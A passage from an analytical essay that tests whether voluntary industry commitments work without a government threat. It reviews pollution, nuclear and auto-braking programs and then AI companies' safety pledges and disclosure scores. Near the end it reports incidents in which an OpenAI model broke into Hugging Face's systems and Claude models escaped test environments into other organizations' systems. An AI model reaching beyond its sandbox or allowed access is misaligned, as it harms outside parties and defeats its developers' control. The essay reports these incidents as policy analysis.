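This comparison can't measure the program's full effect because every plant in it belonged to a company that had promised cuts. If a company kept its promise by cleaning up plants that had made no separate commitment, those cuts would lower the estimated effect of the program. Bi and Khanna (2012) included plants whose companies never joined, and Vidovic and Khanna report that an earlier version of that study found a significant decline. The different comparison groups probably explain part of the difference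 in results.

### Did the cuts last?

In one favorable study, *Is there Life after Death?*, Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016) followed about 20,000 plants until 2013, well after the program ended in 1995. They estimate that participation cut releases of the targeted chemicals by as much as 66 percent during the program and by another 20 to 30 percent afterward. Releases of untargeted chemicals also fell, by up to 27 percent during the program and up to 60 percent afterward.

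Hoang and colleagues argue that companies don't switch innovation on and off, so a short program can change them permanently. That is possible, but the pattern could also be a selection effect, since a lasting difference between the companies that joined and those that did not would produce the same figures. It would be odd for a five-year program to have one of its largest effects on chemicals it did not cover, up to 18 years after it ended. Bi and Khanna found no effect on releases in the years just after the program.

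McGuire and colleagues also studied how participants reduced pollution. They examined about 12,000 plants and found that, while the program ran, participants were more likely than other plants both to prevent waste and to recycle, burn or treat it. After the program ended, participants were still more likely to manage waste they had already produced, but no longer more likely to prevent it. They also shifted toward treatment, the method the EPA liked least. Participants may well have gone on releasing less, but apparently not because of lasting innovation in preventing waste.

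### Fewer inspections as a reason to join

If 33/50 did work, its lack of penalties is a problem for the strong claim. Innes and Sam offer an explanation that involves enforcement. They argue that companies joined because they expected less scrutiny from inspectors, and that they received it. The EPA's official position, however, was that participation was "enforcement neutral", meaning that members would get no relief and companies that refused would get no extra scrutiny.

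Companies that had faced more enforcement were more likely to join. Among participants, 42 percent had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990, compared with 10 percent of non-participants. Much of this gap reflects company size, since the average participant had about seven times as many employees as the average non-participant. After adjusting for size and other differences, Innes and Sam estimate that a recent enforcement action raised the probability of joining by 12 percentage points, in a sample where about half the companies joined.

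The table shows how often regulators inspected or took action against plants under the Clean Air Act, without adjustment.

| Share of plants in an average year | Participants, 1989–91 → 1992–95 | Non-participants, 1989–91 → 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one inspection | 32% → 30% | 25% → 28% |
| At least one enforcement action | 5.2% → 7.5% | 6.1% → 10.6% |

Regulators became stricter in the 1990s, but less so toward participants. After adjustments, Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 participation had reduced the chance of an inspection by 26 percent and of an enforcement action by 44 percent. But inspectors still visited participants' plants slightly more often than other plants, so joining did not remove the threat.

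Companies would value relief from inspections only if they wanted to avoid them, so on Innes and Sam's account, 33/50 had no penalties of its own but its effect depended on penalties under existing law. Their evidence about motives is indirect because they infer companies' expectations from data on which companies joined. A company that had recently faced an enforcement action might also have joined to repair its reputation, or because the action had persuaded its managers to take pollution seriously.

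Innes and Sam also found signs that companies were trying to forestall new rules. Companies were more likely to join, and tended to pollute less, in states where the Sierra Club had more members. Innes and Sam found no evidence that companies joined to win over environmentally minded customers. Vidovic and Khanna add that the EPA was preparing rules for hazardous air pollutants, and that plants getting ready for those rules would have cut some of the 17 chemicals without the program. So even if the most favorable estimates are right, 33/50 cannot count as a program that worked without a threat of regulation.

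### Does inspection relief separate the two programs?

Participants in both programs received some relief from inspections, so its presence or absence does not explain why 33/50 worked and Responsible Care failed. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that Responsible Care members had fewer planned workplace safety inspections, and possibly more lenient ones. They focused on planned inspections because a plant's current performance does not trigger them. The relief was not large enough to lower a member's overall chance of an inspection.

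A more complicated version of the explanation could still be true, in which companies improved where good conduct earned them relief from regulators. Responsible Care members got relief from safety inspectors and had fewer accidents. Companies in 33/50 got relief from air pollution inspectors and, on the favorable estimates, released less toxic pollution. But this pattern rests on a few estimates, some of them disputed, and companies had other reasons to prevent accidents.

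The programs also differed in other ways that could explain the results.

| | Responsible Care | 33/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the terms | The industry's trade association | The EPA |
| What it asked for | More than 100 management practices | Cuts of 33% and then 50% in 17 chemicals |
| Could outsiders check success? | Hardly, as it set no level of emissions | Yes, from public data |
| How long it ran | No end date | About five years |
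| Who took part | Members of the association | Volunteers from many industries |
| Effect on pollution | None, or an increase | Disputed |

With only two programs, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered. 33/50 had a sponsor that could inspect its members, but it also had a clear target, and either could have been enough. The studies of Responsible Care also covered hundreds of chemicals, while those of 33/50 mostly covered 17. A company could have done well on the 17 and badly on the rest.

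The same company could even appear as a success in one literature and a failure in the other. About a fifth of the 33/50 participants in Innes and Sam's sample were chemical companies, and a company could belong to both programs. Hoang and colleagues adjusted for Responsible Care membership for this reason. Comparing chemical plants in both programs, only one, or neither would be more informative than comparing the two programs' average results.

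King and Lenox also compare Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plant operators police one another. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, judged it highly successful and called the government's nuclear regulator its "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute has twice shown the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and one of those times the regulator ordered a shutdown. This is what the claim about credible threats predicts. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, which both make free riding easier to prevent.

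### What reviews of many programs conclude

In *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Darnall and Sides (2008) pooled earlier studies of many programs and found that participants did not, on average, improve more than non-participants. Results were worse in programs that let members monitor themselves, as Responsible Care did in its first decade. This fits Flankova and colleagues' finding that rigorous rules matter.

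Segerson (2018), reviewing research on regulatory threats, counts Khanna and Damon among the scholars who argue that voluntary approaches are most likely to work when backed by a strong threat. Khanna and Damon's main evidence came from 33/50, which had no formal threat, so even researchers who believe the program worked do not take it as proof that threats are unnecessary.

Lyon and Maxwell (2007), in *Environmental Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered*, caution against reading too much into small differences between participants and nonparticipants. Governments often turn to voluntary programs when they lack the political support for anything stronger, so modest results are unsurprising. A program that spreads useful information may also help companies that never join. The faster the information spreads, the smaller the measured difference will be, so a successful program could appear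 to have had no effect.

This argument fits 33/50 better than it fits Responsible Care, because 33/50 offered technical advice on cutting particular chemicals. Shared advice could explain why non-members of Responsible Care improved, but not why members improved more slowly, since members had the same advice and had promised to use it.

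## Whether pressure from outside government can replace the threat

Responsible Care and 33/50 had no penalties of their own, but their members still had to obey environmental law. A harder test for the strong claim would be a program that worked because someone other than the government could punish firms. Insurers can raise premiums, customers can buy elsewhere, and competitors can put pressure on a careless firm. The most promising cases are the American nuclear industry's inspections of its own plants, the private environmental management standard ISO 14001, and carmakers' promise to fit new cars with automatic brakes. Each case depends on who could detect a breach, who could punish it, and whether a regulator could also have intervened.

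### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. American nuclear utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), although no law required them to. Every company with a license to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since.

INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a report by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO's teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant and judge it against standards that often go beyond the law. The company receives a written report and a numerical grade. If it fails to fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the company's chief executive and then its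 board, and INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO also sends its reports to the industry's mutual insurer, and the results affect members' premiums.

INPO's authority took time to build. According to slides by Wallace, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and a review by senior executives then made it stronger. Pressure from INPO can now lead a company to shut down a plant or replace its executives.

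Nuclear operators have an unusually strong reason to police one another, because a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, makes them share the cost of a severe accident at any plant once that plant's own insurance runs out. Suppose one operator's carelessness adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would cost the industry $10 billion. The expected cost is $10 million, or about $450,000 for each of INPO's 22 members, which would pay for some inspections. If the roughly 1,500 firms in King and Lenox's study of chemical plants split the same amount, each would owe less than $7,000, and few would go to much trouble to avoid that.

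INPO's inspectors can therefore detect a breach, and other executives and the insurer can punish it. But if INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule and the company has not reported it, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out. A statute also imposes the operators' shared liability. These arrangements fit Joseph Rees's description of the NRC as a gorilla in the closet, so INPO is not an example of a program that worked without a government threat.

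INPO's effect is also hard to measure. The median American plant can now produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output, which INPO credits partly to its own work. But every operator is a member, so there is no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators would want reliable plants anyway, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

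A better test may be under way. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, which its chair justifies by citing the industry's own safety culture. Several startups are hesitating to join INPO. Of nine companies in a government pilot program for new reactors, only one belongs to INPO's program for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit fully without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

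If other startups think the same way, lighter government oversight will make them less likely to accept oversight from INPO, and the NRC would be wrong to treat INPO's oversight as a replacement for its own. But most of these companies have not yet built a reactor, and INPO is already talking to many of them. Bill Reilly, co-chair of the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, suggested that oil companies might copy INPO, but Claims Journal (2010) reports that he wanted any such body in addition to strong federal regulation.

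### ISO 14001

The International Organization for Standardization, a nongovernmental body, launched ISO 14001 in 1996. To get a certificate, a plant must review its environmental practices, decide who is responsible for them and plan how to correct problems. This costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant. Outside auditors usually check the system each year. But the standard sets no limit on emissions, and it has no clear procedure for punishing a plant that neglects its own plan.

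Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), examined 3,709 American plants subject to the Clean Air Act, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They estimate that certification reduced the time a plant spent out of compliance with air pollution law by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 52 days.

The unadjusted difference is much smaller. Certified plants were out of compliance 11.4 percent of the time and other plants 12.5 percent, a gap of 4 days a year. Over the two years of the study, this is about a week, which may be the source of the one-week figure given earlier. If these averages are right, the larger estimate implies that certified plants would have been out of compliance about 19 percent of the time without certification, far more than plants that never joined.

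That is possible, because plants with mixed records were more likely to seek a certificate than plants that always or never complied. But it means that most of the estimated benefit comes from the statistical adjustments. The averages are also doubtful. Potoski and Prakash give 11.4 percent as the average for the whole sample too, which can't be right if nearly all the plants averaged 12.5 percent. They measured compliance in 2000 and 2001, so for plants that joined during those years, some of the months they counted came before certification.

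Even if the large estimate is correct, it is weak evidence against the strong claim, because a plant can only comply with a law that exists. Plants were more likely to join if inspectors had visited them more often or if their state had stricter rules on hazardous air pollutants. All nine regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed thought a certificate indicated some commitment to the environment, so part of its value may be that it impresses inspectors. Potoski and Prakash say explicitly that they do not claim ISO 14001 would still work if mandatory rules were weaker.

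Findings on pollution itself are mixed. Potoski and Prakash's *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), a study of more than 3,000 plants, found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than others. But Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance*, list four studies that found no relationship between certification and environmental performance. They suggest that some heavy polluters may seek a certificate to reduce public pressure and get fewer inspections, in which case certification might do little to reduce their emissions or might even accompany an increase.

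### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system uses radar or cameras to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the American market promised to make it standard. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, negotiated the promise together with the federal car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Each company agreed to fit the system to at least 95 percent of its lighter vehicles by the production year that began in September 2022. Three years later, the 95 percent target would also cover heavier pickups and vans.

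All 20 automakers fulfilled their pledge on automatic emergency braking. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reports that four companies had reached the first target by August 2019 and 10 by August 2020. The number rose to 12 in 2021 and 15 in 2022. The last five finished in 2023, some after rapid progress in the final year. General Motors raised its share of equipped vehicles from 73 to 98 percent that year, and Porsche from 70 to 96, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). The companies have now met the goal for heavier vehicles as well.

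Breaking this promise would have been easy to detect. Each carmaker reported its figure every year, and IIHS and NHTSA published the figures by company. Anyone who doubted a figure could check whether new cars had the system. Each company also had its own target, whereas the European carmakers shared one for carbon dioxide. A company that missed its target would have faced embarrassment and worse safety ratings, because IIHS and Consumer Reports, a magazine that tests products, gave higher marks to cars with good automatic brakes.

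### Did the carmakers fear a law?

Regulation was a real possibility when the companies signed. In October 2015 NHTSA agreed to begin writing a rule requiring automatic brakes on heavy trucks, and in January 2016 consumer groups petitioned it to do the same for cars. Consumer Watchdog, one of the petitioners, called the companies' promise unenforceable and saw it as a way to evade formal safety rules.

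But IIHS (2016) reported that NHTSA did not think it could realistically impose a rule for cars before 2025. In January 2017 the agency rejected the petition, arguing in the Federal Register (2017) that the promise and the safety ratings would together produce the same benefits as a rule, and sooner. It added that it could still write a rule later if one proved necessary.

The 10 companies that finished by August 2020 are therefore the best evidence against the strong claim. They made most of their progress when the regulator had just declined to act and Congress had not yet ordered it to. The other 10 are weaker evidence, because in November 2021 Congress instructed NHTSA to require automatic brakes, and eight of those companies reached the target only after that.

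A defender of the strong claim could reply that NHTSA had kept a rule in reserve and that the companies knew it. Lyon and Maxwell's explanation of the Chicago Climate Exchange, that even a distant threat can motivate an industry, would apply here too. Nobody seems to have measured what the carmakers believed. But a regulator in almost any industry could write a new rule one day, and if that possibility counts as a credible threat, the strong claim can hardly be tested.

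The carmakers might also have fitted the brakes without promising anything, and because nearly the whole market took part, there is no comparison group. NHTSA's experience with two other safety features, electronic stability control and rear-view technology, offers a rough comparison. Only about 70 percent of vehicles had those features while they were in the agency's rating program, whereas about 90 percent of vehicles built in 2022 had automatic brakes. This suggests the promise achieved something ratings alone would not have, although the technologies differ and Congress had acted by then.

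### What the promise left out

The standard for the braking system was low. A system met it by reducing a car's speed by 10 miles per hour in either of two tests, one at 12 miles per hour and one at 25, so a car traveling at 25 could pass even if it hit the vehicle in front at 15. Yet the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen in crashes above 25 miles per hour, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

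That document is the binding rule Congress had asked for. It requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour, and to brake for pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA expects it to save at least 362 lives a year. The carmakers' trade association sued to block it in January 2025, calling it "practically impossible with available technology", according to Carrier Management (2025).

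The industry's objections may have had merit. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031, because 2025 models had trouble avoiding collisions at high speeds and in poor light. Still, the companies had volunteered to do something they already knew how to do and resisted a much more demanding version.

The automakers' promise also let them choose which vehicles to equip with automatic brakes. The target for heavier vehicles applied to a company's whole output, so General Motors already met it in 2023 even though only 6 percent of its heavier vehicles, which pose the most danger to other road users, had the brakes.

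Private pressure has since gone beyond what carmakers promised. NHTSA worried that they might be slow to add brakes that detect pedestrians, because these protect someone other than the buyer. But IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that today's systems typically can detect pedestrians, and credits this partly to IIHS's pedestrian tests. Insurers have an incentive to protect pedestrians because they pay when a policyholder injures one. That incentive depends on the courts, however, because an insurer pays only if the law holds the driver liable.

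### What each kind of pressure requires

Six groups could in principle take the government's place. The table lists what each can do to a firm and when it is likely to do so.

| Who applies pressure | How they can punish a firm | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buy from someone else | They can compare firms, and they care about the harm |
| Insurers | Charge more or refuse cover | They would have to pay for the harm, and the firm needs insurance |
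| Investors | Sell shares or replace managers | The harm would eventually cost the company money |
| Courts | Award damages | Victims can prove who harmed them, and the law gives them a claim |
| Peers | Shame, expel or report the firm | They would share the loss, and they can see inside one another's operations |
| Staff | Refuse, resign or report the firm | They can speak safely, and someone will act on what they say |

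Business customers may put more effective pressure on firms than the public does. Potoski and Prakash interviewed three plant managers, and only one described an ISO 14001 certificate as a signal to consumers. But Ford was requiring its suppliers to get certified, and a supplier that refused could lose a large contract.

Investors can reward a self-regulation program for calming the public even if it does not reduce pollution. Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the program raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about the danger of their plants. In its early years, before members needed outside certification, the program did not reduce their pollution.

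Courts are part of the government, so lawsuits do not replace the state, although they can work without a regulator. Lawsuits can also interfere with other kinds of pressure. INPO's inspectors depend on employees who speak frankly about problems at their plant, so INPO expects its members to keep its reports confidential and avoid using them in litigation. Employees often know about a breach before anyone else does, but none of these cases provides much evidence that employees can enforce a promise by themselves.

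All six groups need to know how well a firm is performing, but the public doesn't always need to know. INPO's grades are secret, but the chief executives and the insurer, who can act on them, do see them. An ISO 14001 auditor looks mainly at a plant's management system, so a customer who relies on the certificate learns little about the plant's emissions. Firms also tend to improve whatever their observers measure. Carmakers met a test at 25 miles per hour long before they could reliably avoid crashes at 60, and European carmakers did better in the laboratory than on the road.

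### Is a government threat a precondition?

The braking promise makes it hard to argue that voluntary programs never work without a credible government threat. Half the companies kept the promise early, when a binding rule was neither close nor likely. The fall in accidents under Responsible Care is also evidence against that claim, because companies had their own reasons to prevent explosions. So calling the threat a "precondition" is too strong, at least for improvements that are visible, fairly cheap, and beneficial to the firm or its customers.

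The evidence better supports the weaker claim that someone with power over a firm must be able to detect and punish a broken promise, unless keeping the promise pays for itself. King similarly writes that effective programs need impartial checks on compliance and a way to punish members, which can come from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. Responsible Care lacked both in its first decade, whereas INPO and the braking promise had them.

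The weaker statement becomes untestable if every lost sale counts as a punishment, because it then means only that firms do what is good for them. To make it testable, someone has to specify in advance who will check on the firm, what they will measure, and what they will do if the firm fails. Detection and punishment may also not be enough if the promise requires little, as it did with the low-speed braking tests.

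Even if the weaker statement is true, the government is still needed. Customers and investors have little reason to punish a firm for harming strangers, and insurers have a reason mainly when the law makes someone pay for the harm. Private enforcement looks strongest in the nuclear industry, but even there it relies on a regulator that can close plants and a statute that makes operators share the cost of accidents.

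## How AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

Anyone can check whether a new car has automatic brakes, but AI companies have mostly promised internal measures, such as testing a model before release or protecting it from theft. Outsiders usually learn whether a company kept such a promise only if the company publishes evidence or something goes wrong.

### Four sets of promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) describes the terms. The companies promised to try to make a model behave dangerously before releasing it, with help from outside testers, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and other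 companies. They promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. They also promised to reward people who report security flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what each model can and cannot do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as cancer detection.

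The White House set no penalty for breaking these promises and created no way to monitor whether companies kept them. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could release a model no better than GPT-4, then one of the leading models, without having promised anything about it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

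The signatories said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. In 2023 such regulations seemed a real possibility, and that October President Biden issued an executive order that made some reporting mandatory. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, that would name the levels of risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those levels. This promise is much stronger than any of the White House commitments, but each company set its own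 limits and decided how much outsiders would take part in assessing the risks.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The commitment sets out four layers of control. First, a company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and prevent them from hacking other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an independent auditor or evaluator should also assess them. Fourth, a committee of independent directors should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's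 findings or give them to the government.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced a mechanism to enforce it. The wording is weak even for a voluntary program. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use "will" only for their promises to meet regularly and establish safety standards.

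That promise could matter because Trump's signature might reassure AI companies that the government will tolerate some coordination, though the accord includes no antitrust waiver. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government to waive antitrust rules so that AI companies could work together on safety. Antitrust law had stopped American drug companies from enforcing their pledge on prices in 1993.

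The signatories also wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. But *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that earlier the same day Trump had promised to neither limit AI development nor support calls for "guardrails". The companies were therefore not responding to a threat of regulation from the president, although they may have feared Congress, the states or foreign governments.

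On December 3, the companies agreed on deadlines with a White House task force. By the end of the year, each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls would follow by January 31, 2027. The companies only "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

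No deadline has passed yet, so nobody can say whether the companies have kept this promise. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every December deadline before an auditor has examined anything. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. Even full compliance might therefore change little, as when the food retailer announced sodium targets it had already met.

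The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9, signed by six countries and ten companies. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). They promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems, and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. The signatories state in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) that no country, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone, but they set no common limits on risk and no deadlines.

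The table compares the four sets of promises. None includes a penalty for breaking it.

| | Who signed | Main duties | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 companies | Test models, protect them and report on them | Outside testers, but nobody monitors compliance |
| Seoul, 2024 | 20 companies | Publish a safety framework and stop if risks are intolerable | Each company decides |
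| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | 6 companies and President Trump | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | An auditor that the company hires |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 companies and 6 countries | Shutdown mechanisms and incident alerts | Testing "where appropriate" |

### What companies disclosed about the 2023 commitments

Only the White House commitments have been in place long enough for a detailed study. Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect employees who might steal model weights. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues blame many of the disagreements on the vague wording of the commitments.

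| Company | Share of indicators met | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | July 2023 |
| Anthropic | 80% | July 2023 |
| Google | 77% | July 2023 |
| Microsoft | 73% | July 2023 |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% | July 2023 |
| IBM | 53% | September 2023 |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% | September 2023 |
| Cohere | 43% | September 2023 |
| Inflection | 37% | July 2023 |
| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% | September 2023 |
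| Apple | 13% | July 2024 |

The companies' average score was 53 percent. (The text of Wang and colleagues' paper gives Adobe 37 percent, but the paper's averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50.) Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. Both groups were scored more than 15 months after signing, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect.

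Inflection scored low, unlike the other six early signatories. It was also the only one of the seven that did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on meeting such commitments. Its score suggests that signing early mattered less than belonging to the forum or being a large developer with staff to write safety documents. But Inflection had also lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, and that alone could explain its low score.

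Companies did much better on some indicators than on others.

| Indicator | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Reports uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Tests for every kind of risk listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Gives safety teams real authority or resources | 2 |
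| Has a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described what its model could do, which also advertises the model. This fits the earlier evidence that firms most readily keep promises that benefit them. But self-interest doesn't explain everything, because half of the companies earned no credit for rewarding people who report security flaws, even though such reports benefit the companies.

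Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none met all three indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results. The companies' individual scores support the lower figure, because three companies met two indicators each and the other two can have met only one each, for a total of 8 out of 48, or about 17 percent.

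### Disclosure, safety and the missing comparison group

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ a good deal from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well but describe none of its precautions, to avoid helping thieves, or it might publish an impressive policy that its staff ignore. Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a helpful step even if it did something else that undermined that step. For example, Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

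Eight of the 16 companies did not make models that generate sound or images, so Wang and colleagues gave them full credit on the four indicators for labeling such content. Removing those 32 points lowers the overall average from 53 to 50 percent.

The scores also do not show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. The study did not include companies that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral, which could have served as a comparison group. The researchers' automated search also went back to the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so a company could in principle receive credit for something it had done before making any commitment, as companies in the 33/50 program did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show whether they have changed their behavior.

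Scoring the same 16 companies again today would help test the weak claim. The existing scores cover practices up to three weeks before Biden left office, when the White House still supported federal regulation. If the companies disclosed less in the United States after that support disappeared, but not in Europe, the loss of the regulatory threat would be a plausible reason. A decline in both places would be harder to interpret, because competition between AI companies also intensified.

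### Safety frameworks that companies can relax

The Seoul promise is easier to track, at least in its first stage, because a company either publishes a framework or does not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in its 2025 survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 had signed in Seoul, so after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories still had no published framework that METR counted. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months and took about six.

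It is harder to tell whether a company follows its framework. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish detailed safety information until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honoring them. The commitments require transparency but don't specify how soon after a release companies must provide it, so both sides could defend their interpretations.

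A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 so that it may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

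Anthropic made the largest change. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In the February 2026 version, it no longer promised to stop regardless of what competitors did. It separated the steps it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. It also replaced some firm commitments with public goals, and said it would grade its own progress toward them. It promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances.

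Anthropic gave several reasons. It said the science of testing models was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company might be unable to implement the strictest security measures without government help. It also said the federal government had been slow to act. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It said it could have defined the strictest safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

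A clause that lets a company weaken its safeguards to match its rivals is easier to justify for misuse than for loss of control. Suppose two companies each have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, and strict safeguards would cut this to 0.5 percent. If the danger is that a company loses control of its own model, each model is a separate source of risk. The total chance of a disaster is about 4 percent if neither company is strict and 2.5 percent if one is, so strict safeguards at one company are worth having even if the other lacks them. If the danger is that a criminal will use a model to build a weapon, the criminal can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so strict safeguards at only one company achieve very little.

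If companies had been keeping these promises because they feared regulation, they should have weakened them as that fear faded. The timing partly fits, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their clauses within three months of Trump's return to office. But Anthropic's policy had included a similar clause since October 2024, before the election. Competition explains the changes at least as well, and is the reason the companies gave. The two explanations overlap, though, since a law binding every company would also have removed the worry about rivals.

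### The warnings at OpenAI

In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier, according to a New York Times report based on company emails and summarized by Duball. Executives had asked for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without adequate security checks.

OpenAI had the highest score in Wang and colleagues' study, at 83 percent. But one of the five indicators it missed was whether it empowered its trust and safety teams, which required evidence that such a team had enough resources or the authority to act. That mark was based on 2024 documents and is not direct evidence about the security staff who gave these warnings. Still, it concerned the kind of weakness that the emails later revealed, and readers could not have seen that weakness from the overall score.

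Mascellino reports that companies other than OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident. Ordinary computer crime law already applied to the companies, so these failures happened despite the threat of penalties. But a penalty influences a decision only if the decision-maker thinks a violation might occur, and executives who did not expect a test to go wrong would not have expected to need a legal defense.

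If fear of the law had governed OpenAI's testing, the company should have responded to the warnings by delaying, or at least by explaining in writing why the tests were safe enough to continue. The reported neglect could mean that OpenAI felt little legal pressure over its internal tests, or that it feared the law but misjudged the danger. The emails described in the press aren't enough to tell which.

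The disclosures are similarly ambiguous. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a firm confesses when it is likely enough to be caught. An intrusion can leave traces on the victim's computers, so a company that stays silent risks the victim disclosing it first. Some laws also require developers to report serious incidents. Testing whether companies volunteer bad news would require examining failures that no outsider could discover.

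### When companies held back

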